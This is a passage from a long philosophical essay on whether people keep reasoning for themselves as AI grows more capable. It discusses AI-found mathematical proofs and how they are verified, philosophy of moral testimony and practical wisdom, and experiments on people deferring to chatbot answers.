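Jäger uses "Socratic authority" for someone who helps people understand a subject by giving them new reasons and showing them how to rearrange the ones they have. The boy's wrong answers contained a good reason, since the sides did have to be longer than two feet and shorter than four. Socrates helped him use that reason instead of telling him to drop it.

A Socratic authority need not know the answer. Socrates did in this case, but a good supervisor often doesn't know how her student's research will turn out. Jäger treats authority as relative to what a person wants, because one source may know more while another understands more. A machine that answered every question with a perfectly reliable "yes" or "no" would be an excellent authority for someone who wanted the truth, but a poor one for someone who wanted to know why.

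Chatbots can hold back the answer, as Socrates did, for anyone who asks. But Socrates chose to do so without the boy asking, whereas a person using a chatbot usually has to make that choice herself, perhaps when she wants to finish.

### How far is too far?

Jäger thinks the distance between an authority and a layperson can be too small or too great. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, the first is hardly an authority for the second. But an expert may rely on so much background knowledge and technical vocabulary that the layperson can't benefit from talking to her. How much distance is too much depends partly on what the layperson wants. A patient can benefit from a pill even if its inventor knows far more than he does, but he may get nothing from the inventor's lecture.

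A far more capable AI would seem to make this problem much worse. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz recalls arguing in 2022 that transferring understanding between biological and artificial intelligence would become a fundamental challenge. But listeners fail to follow experts for two reasons, and being more able helps an expert with one of them.

Sometimes a student fails to understand because the teacher explains poorly. A professor may skip a step because it has seemed obvious to her for thirty years, or because she has only ten minutes before her next class. A better teacher would find out which step the student was missing and, if three explanations failed, try a fourth. An AI system that was good at this could know far more than the professor and still be easier to learn from.

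At other times the subject itself is the obstacle to understanding. Suppose a theorem holds because each of 100,000 separate cases works out, with no pattern to them, and each case takes a minute to check. Checking them all would take a person about ten months of full-time work. She would then know that every case worked but have no better idea of why the theorem was true. Even an infinitely patient teacher could not help her, because there would be nothing more to explain.

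So whether AI narrows the distance depends on how many of its discoveries have explanations that a person could follow. The length of a computer-checked proof is a poor guide to whether it has one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has many consequences for prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. At five seconds a line, reading it would take about twelve years of full-time work. But Lean code spells out many steps that a mathematician would see at a glance, and first proofs are often much longer than they need to be, so there may be a version that a person could learn in a year.

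### "Some alien craziness"

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about a kind of puzzle with thousands of dials, each numbered, say, from 1 to 100. Wires join some of the dials in pairs, and each wire has a rule, such as that the second dial must be 7 higher than the first, wrapping around from 100 to 1. If some setting satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by setting one dial and following the wires. The conjecture is about puzzles in which the rules can't all be satisfied. Roughly, it is that if the dials have enough numbers, no fast method can reliably tell a puzzle in which some setting satisfies 99% of the rules from one in which no setting satisfies even 1%, unless a huge class of problems that seem hard are in fact easy. If the conjecture is true, then for many practical problems the standard ways of finding approximate answers are about as good as any fast method can be.

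OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean, a proof-checking program, had certified the proof, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far.

He also published text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. When she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what the proof's central test was supposed to achieve, the model pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. The construction was new to her, and she called it "some alien craziness".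 She still suspected that a more natural proof existed.

Moshkovitz had never doubted that the conjecture was true, although many of her colleagues had. Learning only that it was true added nothing to what she already believed, and she still had a great deal to find out.

These were her reactions on the first evening, so they are weak evidence of how strange the proof will seem in a year. Several of her complaints were about the writing, which people and AI systems can improve, but the strangeness of the construction may be harder to remove. Her use of Astra is also relevant to the question of distance, because one AI system was helping her read what another had written.

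### The theorem that was too weak

In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe three of the four fundamental forces of nature, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains. Physicists were happy with it, but according to 4 gravitons, mathematicians wanted a proof that the quantum version exists, in the sense that its equations define something consistent. OpenAI announced an AI proof of this in late October 2026.

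OpenAI gave the proof to an outside committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists the tasks of such committees: understand the proof, verify it, write an account people can read, check that it credits earlier work, and decide how to release it.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) began with the Lean version. In a 3 November statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they reported that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written one. In a 25 November statement, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced.

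At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak". Proving it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on.

The committee had to understand Yang–Mills theory very well to notice the weakness, but they didn't have to understand the proof. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version is 1,147 pages long and that the committee planned to publish it after the Lean version. When the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, they marked each item as unassessed. They also planned meetings to help physicists understand the results. Referees have traditionally accepted a proof because they could follow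 it, but here the experts accepted the theorem first and left much of the work of understanding it for later.

### Who discovers, checks and understands

AI systems discovered both proofs, although people had posed the problems and done the earlier work. Some human experts were still trying to find a proof first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. People can also build on what AI finds. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding at least part of it.

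Lean now does much of the checking, but people still have to confirm that the formal statements are the right ones, and that work is falling behind. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warned that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had done them systematically. Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through. None of this makes the checked proofs doubtful in general, and the three papers OpenAI had to withdraw because of a sign error had no Lean code.

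AI systems now check people too. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test of 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get nearly 90% of them right. When the organisers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it found subtle mistakes in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now gives the model one of his old papers each day, and it has comments on nearly all of them.

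Some questions in physics have no equivalent of Lean. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that researchers have used Astra to develop a proposal about quantum gravity that neither an experiment nor a machine can test. For now, a physicist can check a proposal like this only by understanding the argument and thinking about whether it makes sense.

People still have to understand things for themselves, with whatever help they can get. Whether or not Astra understands the Unique Games proof, it can't understand it for Moshkovitz. Kagan-Kans suggests that AI might, at least for a while, let physicists calculate less and spend more time on concepts. This is plausible for people who already have a feel for the subject, but many of them developed that feel by doing calculations, and their students may do far fewer.

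### Two earlier pictures

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which *Nature* published in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, make all the discoveries and share them through direct links between their minds. Ordinary scientists can't use these links, so they study translations of metahuman papers, which lose a lot, and take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. The editorial defends this as worthwhile science, partly because humans may find uses for a discovery that metahumans overlooked.

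Chiang was right that interpreting other minds' results could become a scientist's job. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, describes Gross's group as a collaboration "to interpret an AI result". Chiang also saw that scientists might carry on for reasons other than being first. But the scientists in his story have little chance to question the metahumans, who have no great interest in explaining themselves, whereas Moshkovitz could ask an AI system about the proof on the evening it came out. Human mathematicians were also still improving on AI results in 2026, though that may not last.

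In *The End of Insight*, written for Edge in 2006, the applied mathematician Steven Strogatz worried that mathematicians were increasingly able to find out what was true without understanding why. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, by which four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. Its 1976 proof relied on a computer to check a long list of cases. He expected the same to happen in physics and then in other sciences, until people had to accept scientific results on authority.

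The Unique Games proof fits Strogatz's description very well, as of 7 October. He was also right to expect physics to be next. His fear about authority seems less accurate for mathematics, because people can run Lean instead of taking a professor's word that a proof's steps are valid. He also had in mind computers that produced answers but couldn't discuss them. He was right if the proof is more like the 100,000 cases, but if it has an explanation that people can follow, an AI system may help them find it, and the loss of insight could be temporary.

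### Who wants to know why?

Premise 2, that it is rational to defer to a source known to be more reliable, is good advice for someone who wants true beliefs. But raising a system's accuracy from 99.9% to 100% brings the man with the triangle no closer to following the proof. If he wants to understand it, he has a reason to think about it himself, however reliable the system becomes. He can get hints and corrections from the system, but he won't understand the proof if he leaves all the thinking to it.

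Greater reliability does weaken one of his reasons, which is that understanding is useful. Because he followed the proof, he could tell that the theorem fails on a globe. An excellent adviser that was always with him could tell him so whenever it mattered. A person who wants to understand only to avoid mistakes might then reasonably stop trying. People who want to understand for its own sake would still have a reason to do so.

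It is unclear how many people want to understand an answer as well as know it, or which questions they feel this way about. Huxiu reports that physicists disagree about whether they would give up human physics in exchange for the answers. Even a specialist's curiosity can be narrow. Henry Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that he hadn't heard of the Jacobian conjecture before AI disproved it. But another batch of results included a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student, and he felt the importance of the problems in that batch "in my bones". If people come to care about a question by working on it, those who never work on anything difficult may want to understand fewer things. The wish to understand would then protect human reasoning less reliably than it seems to, since it would partly depend on people having reasoned already.

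Nearly everyone wants to understand something, even though most people are not enthusiasts about anything like this. A man with asthma mainly wants to stop coughing, and a woman whose boiler has broken wants hot water. But a widow may want to know why her husband's illness went unnoticed for so long, and a man may want to know why his restaurant failed after ten good years. An accurate one-line answer would probably not satisfy either of them. They would ask further questions and go back over what they remembered, which takes no special training. People also want to understand why something is right or wrong, which raises problems of its own.

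Even so, the wish to understand would preserve less human reasoning than one might hope, because following a good explanation takes much less thought than finding one. The proof about the triangle, for example, takes a minute to follow. The restaurant owner might understand the failure better after an evening with an AI system's explanation of his accounts than after a month going through them himself. He might also feel that he understood a clear explanation when he did not, and stop there. He could test his understanding by working out whether the restaurant would have survived with a lower rent, and only then asking the system.

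## Practical and moral judgement

Many philosophers who would take a doctor's word about medication think there is something odd about taking anyone's word about right and wrong. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument for displacement (that it is rational to defer to a source known to be more reliable) may not hold for moral questions. People would then have a reason to keep thinking about those questions however good AI became, though they might not act on that reason.

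### Eleanor and her friend

Alison Hills gave the debate one of its standard examples in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has realised that it may be wrong. Instead of thinking about it further, she asks a normally reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. This seems objectionable in a way that taking her friend's word on whether pigs feel pain would not.

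Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a bare verdict like this "pure moral testimony". She has no objection to moral advice, where the listener hears someone's reasons and assesses them. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Hills thinks she lacks moral understanding, which involves six abilities:

1. following someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explaining it in her own words;
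3. concluding that it is wrong from the reasons that make it wrong;
4. drawing the right conclusion from similar reasons in a similar case;
5. giving the right reasons when she knows only that it is wrong;
6. giving the right reasons in a similar case.

Suppose eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer. Someone who understood this could work out that eating mussels, which have no brain, may be fine and that buying eggs from caged hens probably isn't, but Eleanor would have to ask her friend again. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. For example, Eleanor might understand the problem better after a morning in a slaughterhouse than after any explanation.

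An always-available adviser could tell Eleanor about mussels and eggs, but Hills has another argument that doesn't depend on usefulness. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he isn't responding to whatever makes cheating wrong. She concludes that his action is right but has no moral worth.

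The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees, arguing that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason and acts on it. The shopkeeper seems to be in the same position. Hills replies that this view makes it hard to say what the doctor has that the patient lacks. The difference matters more in some cases than others. A man in hospital may not care why the nurse brings his tablets on time, but he would care if he learned that his son visits only because a chatbot said he should.

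Robert Howell worries about character instead. Someone who learns from a trusted source that she should give a lot of money to the needy may know that this is right and still not want to do it. Hills answers that the same can happen to someone who reached the conclusion by herself, and that a true belief taken on trust can be a first step towards caring.

Hills is describing an ideal that she doesn't think everyone should try to live up to. A temperate person can stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't shouldn't follow that example. Similarly, some people with poor moral judgement do better to find someone to tell them what to do. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short blog post, goes further. It grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that this makes relying on it bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored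 it. That seems right, because Eleanor can give up meat today on her friend's word and spend the next month working out why.

### McGrath's puzzle

Deferring to someone else about a moral question seems stranger than deferring to a geographer about geography. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this as a difficulty for moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes about them. People readily defer to scientists about deep and unobvious facts because scientists are better placed to discover them. If there are also deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger.

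If moral judgements merely express a person's own attitudes, this is easy to explain, since Eleanor has no reason to borrow her friend's attitudes. On that view, a superintelligence couldn't be more reliable than people about morality, because there would be no moral truths to be reliable about. But Hills points out that subtler versions of the view allow for moral truth and knowledge, so the puzzle arises for them too.

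Another explanation for refusing to defer on moral questions is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are. Hills thinks this is only part of the explanation. People who refuse to defer also think it is important to work out the answer themselves, even though their own judgement is just as hard to check.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it is deference to an equal, which is suspicious on any subject. At least some people see others as their moral equals. In an experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people learned that a group or an AI model disagreed with their moral verdicts, and one participant said, "I think we are all equally informed about morality".

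If moral deference is odd only because people are equals, it would not be odd to defer to an AI system that people knew to be a much better judge. If Hills is right, deference would still fall short of the ideal, because even a perfect verdict would leave Eleanor without understanding. Both explanations seem partly right. If Eleanor knew that her friend was never wrong, she would be foolish to go on eating meat, but she still couldn't tell her family why she had stopped.

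### Peter and the wedding

Karen Jones's example of Peter supports deferring to others on some moral questions. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism and can recognise blatant cases, but he often misses subtler ones. When the women he lives with call a prospective housemate sexist, he can't always see why. Jones thinks he should take their word for it, because if he waited until he understood, he might help to let in someone who would make their lives worse. Hills accepts that people like Peter, who have good reason to distrust their own judgement, may defer.

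*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that such cases are ordinary. For example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents have offered less than half of the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, for more. They will have to pay whatever their parents don't, so they have an interest in deciding that it would be fair. Thinking about it for longer may only give them better excuses, so they do well to ask a friend whose judgement they trust and accept her answer.

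Sliwa thinks Eleanor's mistake was to rely on one friend about a controversial question, since another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Someone who owns a painting that may be a Monet has the same problem if the experts disagree about it. Sliwa also discusses a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. This is bizarre because he shouldn't need to ask, but since he does, he is right to phone.

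On Sliwa's account, moral deference becomes more reasonable as the available sources get better. An AI system would not be paying for any of the wedding, and if people knew that it was reliable even on controversial questions, Eleanor could rely on it too. But Sliwa distinguishes between relying on someone for a belief and letting them make one's decisions. Her example is Maria, who has no confidence in herself and leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa says Maria seems to have "given up as an agent". A person could end up in Maria's position by asking an AI system a series of questions, each of them sensible.

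### Practical wisdom needs practice

Aristotle called good judgement about how to act and live *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In 2022 Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued that AI will erode it, even if AI makes fairer decisions than people do. In their example, someone gets a call asking for money for the orphans of police officers. She has to judge quickly whether the request is genuine, what she can afford this month, how much she has already given, and whether other causes matter more. Aristotle thought that people become generous by making many such judgements well.

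Many people get much of this practice at work, where they decide whom to hire or which loans to approve. Eisikovits and Feldman argue that as AI takes over these decisions, people will get worse at making them, and perhaps at making private decisions too. They also argue, following Aristotle, that exercising judgement is a large part of living well, so people would lose something valuable even if every decision improved.

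They illustrate this with Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. She tried a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun after losing his job and panicking about feeding his family. Forer sentenced him to 11 months and let him go out to work during the day. A higher court insisted on the minimum sentence, which was longer. She imposed it and then resigned. Forer still had her ability to judge but had lost the chance to use it. Her case is also an awkward example for a worry about excellent AI, because the sentencing rule seems to have produced a worse decision than hers.

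The prediction that people will lose practical judgement rests mostly on Aristotle's account of how they acquire it. Eisikovits and Feldman consider the reply that people could practise in their hobbies and family life. They answer that the losses at work are already happening, whereas a future of secure leisure is hypothetical, and people might spend it passively. But many people already have families to practise in. A loan officer whose bank automates lending may still be bringing up two teenagers, which takes a great deal of practical judgement. Whether approving fewer loans would weaken her judgement as a parent is an empirical question.

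In *Against Moral Deference* (2026), Yang replies that AI could help people develop practical wisdom under the right system of accountability. For example, a bank could require the loan officer to reach her own decision before reading the AI's criticism of it. She would get much better feedback than most loan officers do, but the bank would have to keep paying her, and it may have automated lending to avoid that.

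### A perfect superintelligence

In 2024 Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku asked whether this worry would remain if AI were perfect. They imagined a superintelligence that was better than people at all cognitive work, shared their values and posed no danger to them. They reconstructed the dispute as a conflict between two principles and proposed a third as a compromise:

- The principle of fulfilment: people need to exercise their reason in order to flourish, so they should exercise it as much as possible.
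- The principle of deference: people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, as Bostrom proposed.
- The principle of heed: people should exercise their reason as much as possible while heeding the superintelligence's opinion whenever possible.

A person heeds a superintelligence's opinion by reaching her own judgement, trying to understand the opinion and the reasoning behind it, and comparing the two. If her judgement differs from the opinion, she has probably made a mistake, and she can learn from finding it.

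Tsai and Ku are less clear about what she should do if she has done all this and still disagrees. They expect her to lean towards the superintelligence when its superiority is evident, but the superiority of a perfect superintelligence would always be evident. If she therefore always adopts its answer, she ends up with the same beliefs as someone who defers, only after more thinking. If she sometimes keeps her own answer, she loses the protection against error that was her reason for heeding the superintelligence. It seems better to read them as saying that she should always adopt its answer. The principle of heed is then a rule about how people should spend their time, and the principle of deference determines what they should believe.

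### Why doctors don't make patients less wise

Tsai and Ku also raise a reply based on deference to experts. People defer to doctors and scientists all the time. Tsai and Ku ask whether this undermines people's practical wisdom and, if it doesn't, why deferring to a perfect superintelligence would. They offer the principle of heed but don't directly answer these questions.

Whether relying on AI or experts would displace people's own judgement depends on what they hand over. When a doctor tells a patient that a drug will double her risk of bleeding, he gives her a fact to use in her own judgement. But doctors can also take over the judgement. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors didn't tell patients that they had cancer, because they thought the news would do harm. Those patients lost the chance to decide how to spend their last months. A superintelligence that only answered medical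 questions would do no more damage to practical wisdom than a good doctor does today. One that also told people how to spend their last months would leave them with less to judge, even if its advice was excellent.

Patients also get plenty of practice at making decisions between appointments, which they might not if their adviser were always available.

The comparison also leaves out professionals, the people Eisikovits and Feldman were most worried about. A patient has no skill at diagnosis to lose, but a doctor who accepts a machine's diagnosis every time does. A manager who lets a system choose whom to hire also has a skill to lose, in judging candidates.

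### Walking when one could drive

A defender of deference can object that heeding wastes effort. If the superintelligence's answer is already right, thinking it through won't make it more right. Tsai and Ku reply that efficiency isn't always what matters. People walk or jog to places they could reach faster by car because it is good for their health, and it would be silly to criticise them for being slow. Defenders of deference would presumably accept a lot of effort if correct answers required it, so they can't object to effort as such.

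This reply works if exercising judgement is good for people in something like the way walking is. But exercise isn't a good enough reason to walk to hospital with chest pains, or for a judge to keep a man in jail for an extra week so that she can practise on his case. The comparison is also imperfect because a walker reaches her destination by her own effort, while a perfect superintelligence would correct every mistake made by someone who heeds it. That person would still exercise her judgement, but she may feel, as Forer did, that there isn't much point in the job.

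When cars became common, people walked much less, although most of them knew that walking was good for them. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that people would choose to keep reasoning for themselves when AI could do it for them.

### A dose and a career

The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes questions that people can properly settle by deferring to others from questions that call for firsthand judgement. In a lecture synopsis on the Chinese University of Hong Kong page *Ernest Sosa*, he puts many financial, legal and medical questions in the first group because they call only for information, which is just as useful to someone who doesn't understand it.

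For example, a father wants to know how much paracetamol to give his feverish daughter. She weighs 16 kg, a usual single dose is 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml, so she needs 240 mg, which is 10 ml. If a pharmacist or a machine tells him "10 ml", he has everything he wanted, and doing the sum himself would only add a chance of error.

Suppose a 45-year-old teacher is thinking of leaving her job to make furniture. Some of her questions are like the father's. She needs to know how much of her pension she would lose, what a handmade table sells for, and how many people who retrain are still in the trade five years later. If an AI system can answer these questions correctly, she should ask it.

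Suppose it also tells her, correctly, that if she leaves she has a 90% chance of being glad of it in five years. This is useful too, but she might have an 85% chance of being glad if she stayed, because people get used to most things. As a teacher she would be glad about how her pupils turned out, and as a furniture maker she would be glad about a well-made drawer. She can't work out from the extra five percentage points which she ought to care about more, or whether it would be wrong to leave a class three months before its exams.

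The system could also give her an opinion on those questions, and it might be a wise one. But suppose she leaves only because of that opinion and gets no orders in her first winter. She would have to go back and ask the system what to do next, whereas if she had left because she wanted to make things that last, she could ask herself whether she still wanted to.

Kallestrup and Cavasin, in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, object that Sosa's picture is too simple, because the difference between firsthand and secondhand knowledge doesn't match any division between subjects. A violinist with cancer, for example, might have to choose between a full dose of a drug, which gives her the best chance of survival but will probably numb her fingers, and a lower dose that won't. She can defer on the probabilities, but not so easily on how much life without the violin is worth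 to her. Most important decisions seem to contain both kinds of question. If AI answered only the factual ones, people would have less to think about, but they would often still have the hardest part to do themselves.

### How people rate AI's moral advice

People might defer to AI on moral questions whether or not they ought to. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier part of the research, people rated the model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary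 people.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's columns in training. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of the older model they tested, GPT-4, and gave it one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. In a pilot study, online participants, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's without knowing which was which, and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The panel chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of its members made this comparison, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

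The main experiment had 642 participants, in three groups:

| What participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, labelled | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabelled | 53.7% |

The rise from 27% to 47% suggests that people become much more willing to take moral advice from AI after reading some, but Meincke and his co-authors acknowledge that the question also changed. They asked the first group whose advice they would prefer to receive, and the others which advice was more useful. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is fairer, and it shows that the label lowered preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. In four of the dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. In those cases, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

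Good writing may explain some of the AI's success. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students. Copying Appiah's style makes the comparison with him fairer, but readers may still have mistaken fluent advice for good advice.

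None of these ratings shows that the advice was right, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check it against. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist's verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what its own trainer would say. Agreement with the public doesn't show that advice is right either. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' predictions differed clearly from 940 people's average ratings in 52 of 60 situations. The models failed to predict what people think, but as with the research proposals, better judgement could cause such disagreement as easily as worse judgement.

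The models in these experiments are much weaker than those of late 2026, so people may now rate AI's advice more highly, but they can do so without deferring to it. Appiah and GPT-4 both gave reasons, and a reader who weighs those reasons is taking advice in a way Hills approves of. The interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* suggest that reasons matter to people. One participant dismissed the AI as "simply a soulless machine" that counts how many people it can save. Another, whose AI model gave explanations, at first thought an act categorically wrong but came to see the situation as ambiguous.

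People also seem more willing to let AI enforce moral rules than make moral decisions. In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that the average preference for AI was 46.9 for ensuring that others complied with moral standards and 34.5 for making the moral decisions. In the first case, 35% of participants mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the second. Tom and Sara had a similar reason for asking a friend who wouldn't have to pay for the wedding.

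## Deferring, offloading and ceasing to reason: what experiments show

Premise 3 of the argument for displacement is that people will defer to AI systems that are more reliable than they are. Researchers can already test part of this by giving people questions and access to a chatbot, then recording when they use it and whether they give its answer or their own.

### Three ways to get an answer

Suppose a café owner is wondering whether to open on Mondays. She could list the extra wages, heating and likely sales, and have a chatbot add them up. If the heating came to £9 for the year, she would know something was wrong. This is cognitive offloading, which means handing a defined mental task to a tool while still judging the result. She decides what matters and how the parts of the problem fit together.

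She could instead ask an accountant who has worked for a dozen cafés, and believe him when he tells her that opening on Mondays won't be profitable. This is deference, because she relies on her judgment that he is trustworthy, even though she may be unable to judge his answer. She would reconsider if she found out that he didn't know about the Monday market across the road.

Or she could type "Should I open on Mondays?" into a chatbot, skim a few fluent paragraphs that end in "yes", and order a new sign. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender. She adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny and without forming her own, and never asks whether a chatbot that knows nothing about her café could be right about it.

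Surrender and deference are hard for an observer to tell apart, because in both cases the person does what her source recommends. They differ in what she thought about beforehand, which experiments rarely record.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a mug and a spoon cost £11 together, and the mug costs £10 more than the spoon, how much does the spoon cost? Many people first think of £1, but the answer is 50p.

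Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could ask it anything or ignore it. They didn't know that its instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one, while people without it solved 45.8%. Access also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, and people who happened to get more puzzles with wrong chatbot answers were not reliably less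 confident. A 2026 paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy.

People followed about four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it, but they consulted it on only 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. They therefore adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Many of them would also have gone wrong without the chatbot, since people working alone missed 54% of the puzzles. If those who consulted it would have done about as well alone, its wrong answers raised their error rate from 54% to about 80%, and roughly two-thirds of the people who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

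### Was the chatbot worth having?

Shaw and Nave found that access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it.

If the chatbot were right a fraction *p* of the time, and people behaved as they did in Study 1, they would break even when

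31.5 + (71.0 − 31.5) × *p* = 45.8,

which gives a *p* of about 36%. It may seem odd that people could break even with an adviser less accurate than themselves. They could do so because they were somewhat selective, rejecting 20% of the wrong answers they saw but only 7% of the right ones. Someone who accepted every answer would need the chatbot to be as accurate as she was, or about 46%.

This calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot at the same rates however often it was wrong, although many would presumably give up on one that was usually wrong. It also assumes that the chatbot's mistakes would be about as tempting as these and would fall on the same mixture of easy and hard puzzles. And it gives equal weight to each right answer lost and each one gained. That is fair for puzzles, but if a pharmacist gave one more patient a fatal dose, correcting one more harmless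 mistake would not make up for it.

### Hurrying people and paying them

In the other two studies, everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed puzzle. Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

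| | Solved without the chatbot | Solved with the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64% | 63% |

A chatbot that was wrong half the time helped in every condition except the last, which had bonuses and feedback. These made people harder to mislead. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20.0%, and followed 92.2% of the right ones, up from 87.6%. But they also became much better at solving the puzzles alone. By the same calculation as before, the chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time for people using it to do as well as they did alone.

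Even the participants who got bonuses and feedback did far worse when the chatbot was wrong (45.5%) than when it was right (81.0%). Because they got both, the study can't show which of the two helped.

### Surrender or reasonable deference?

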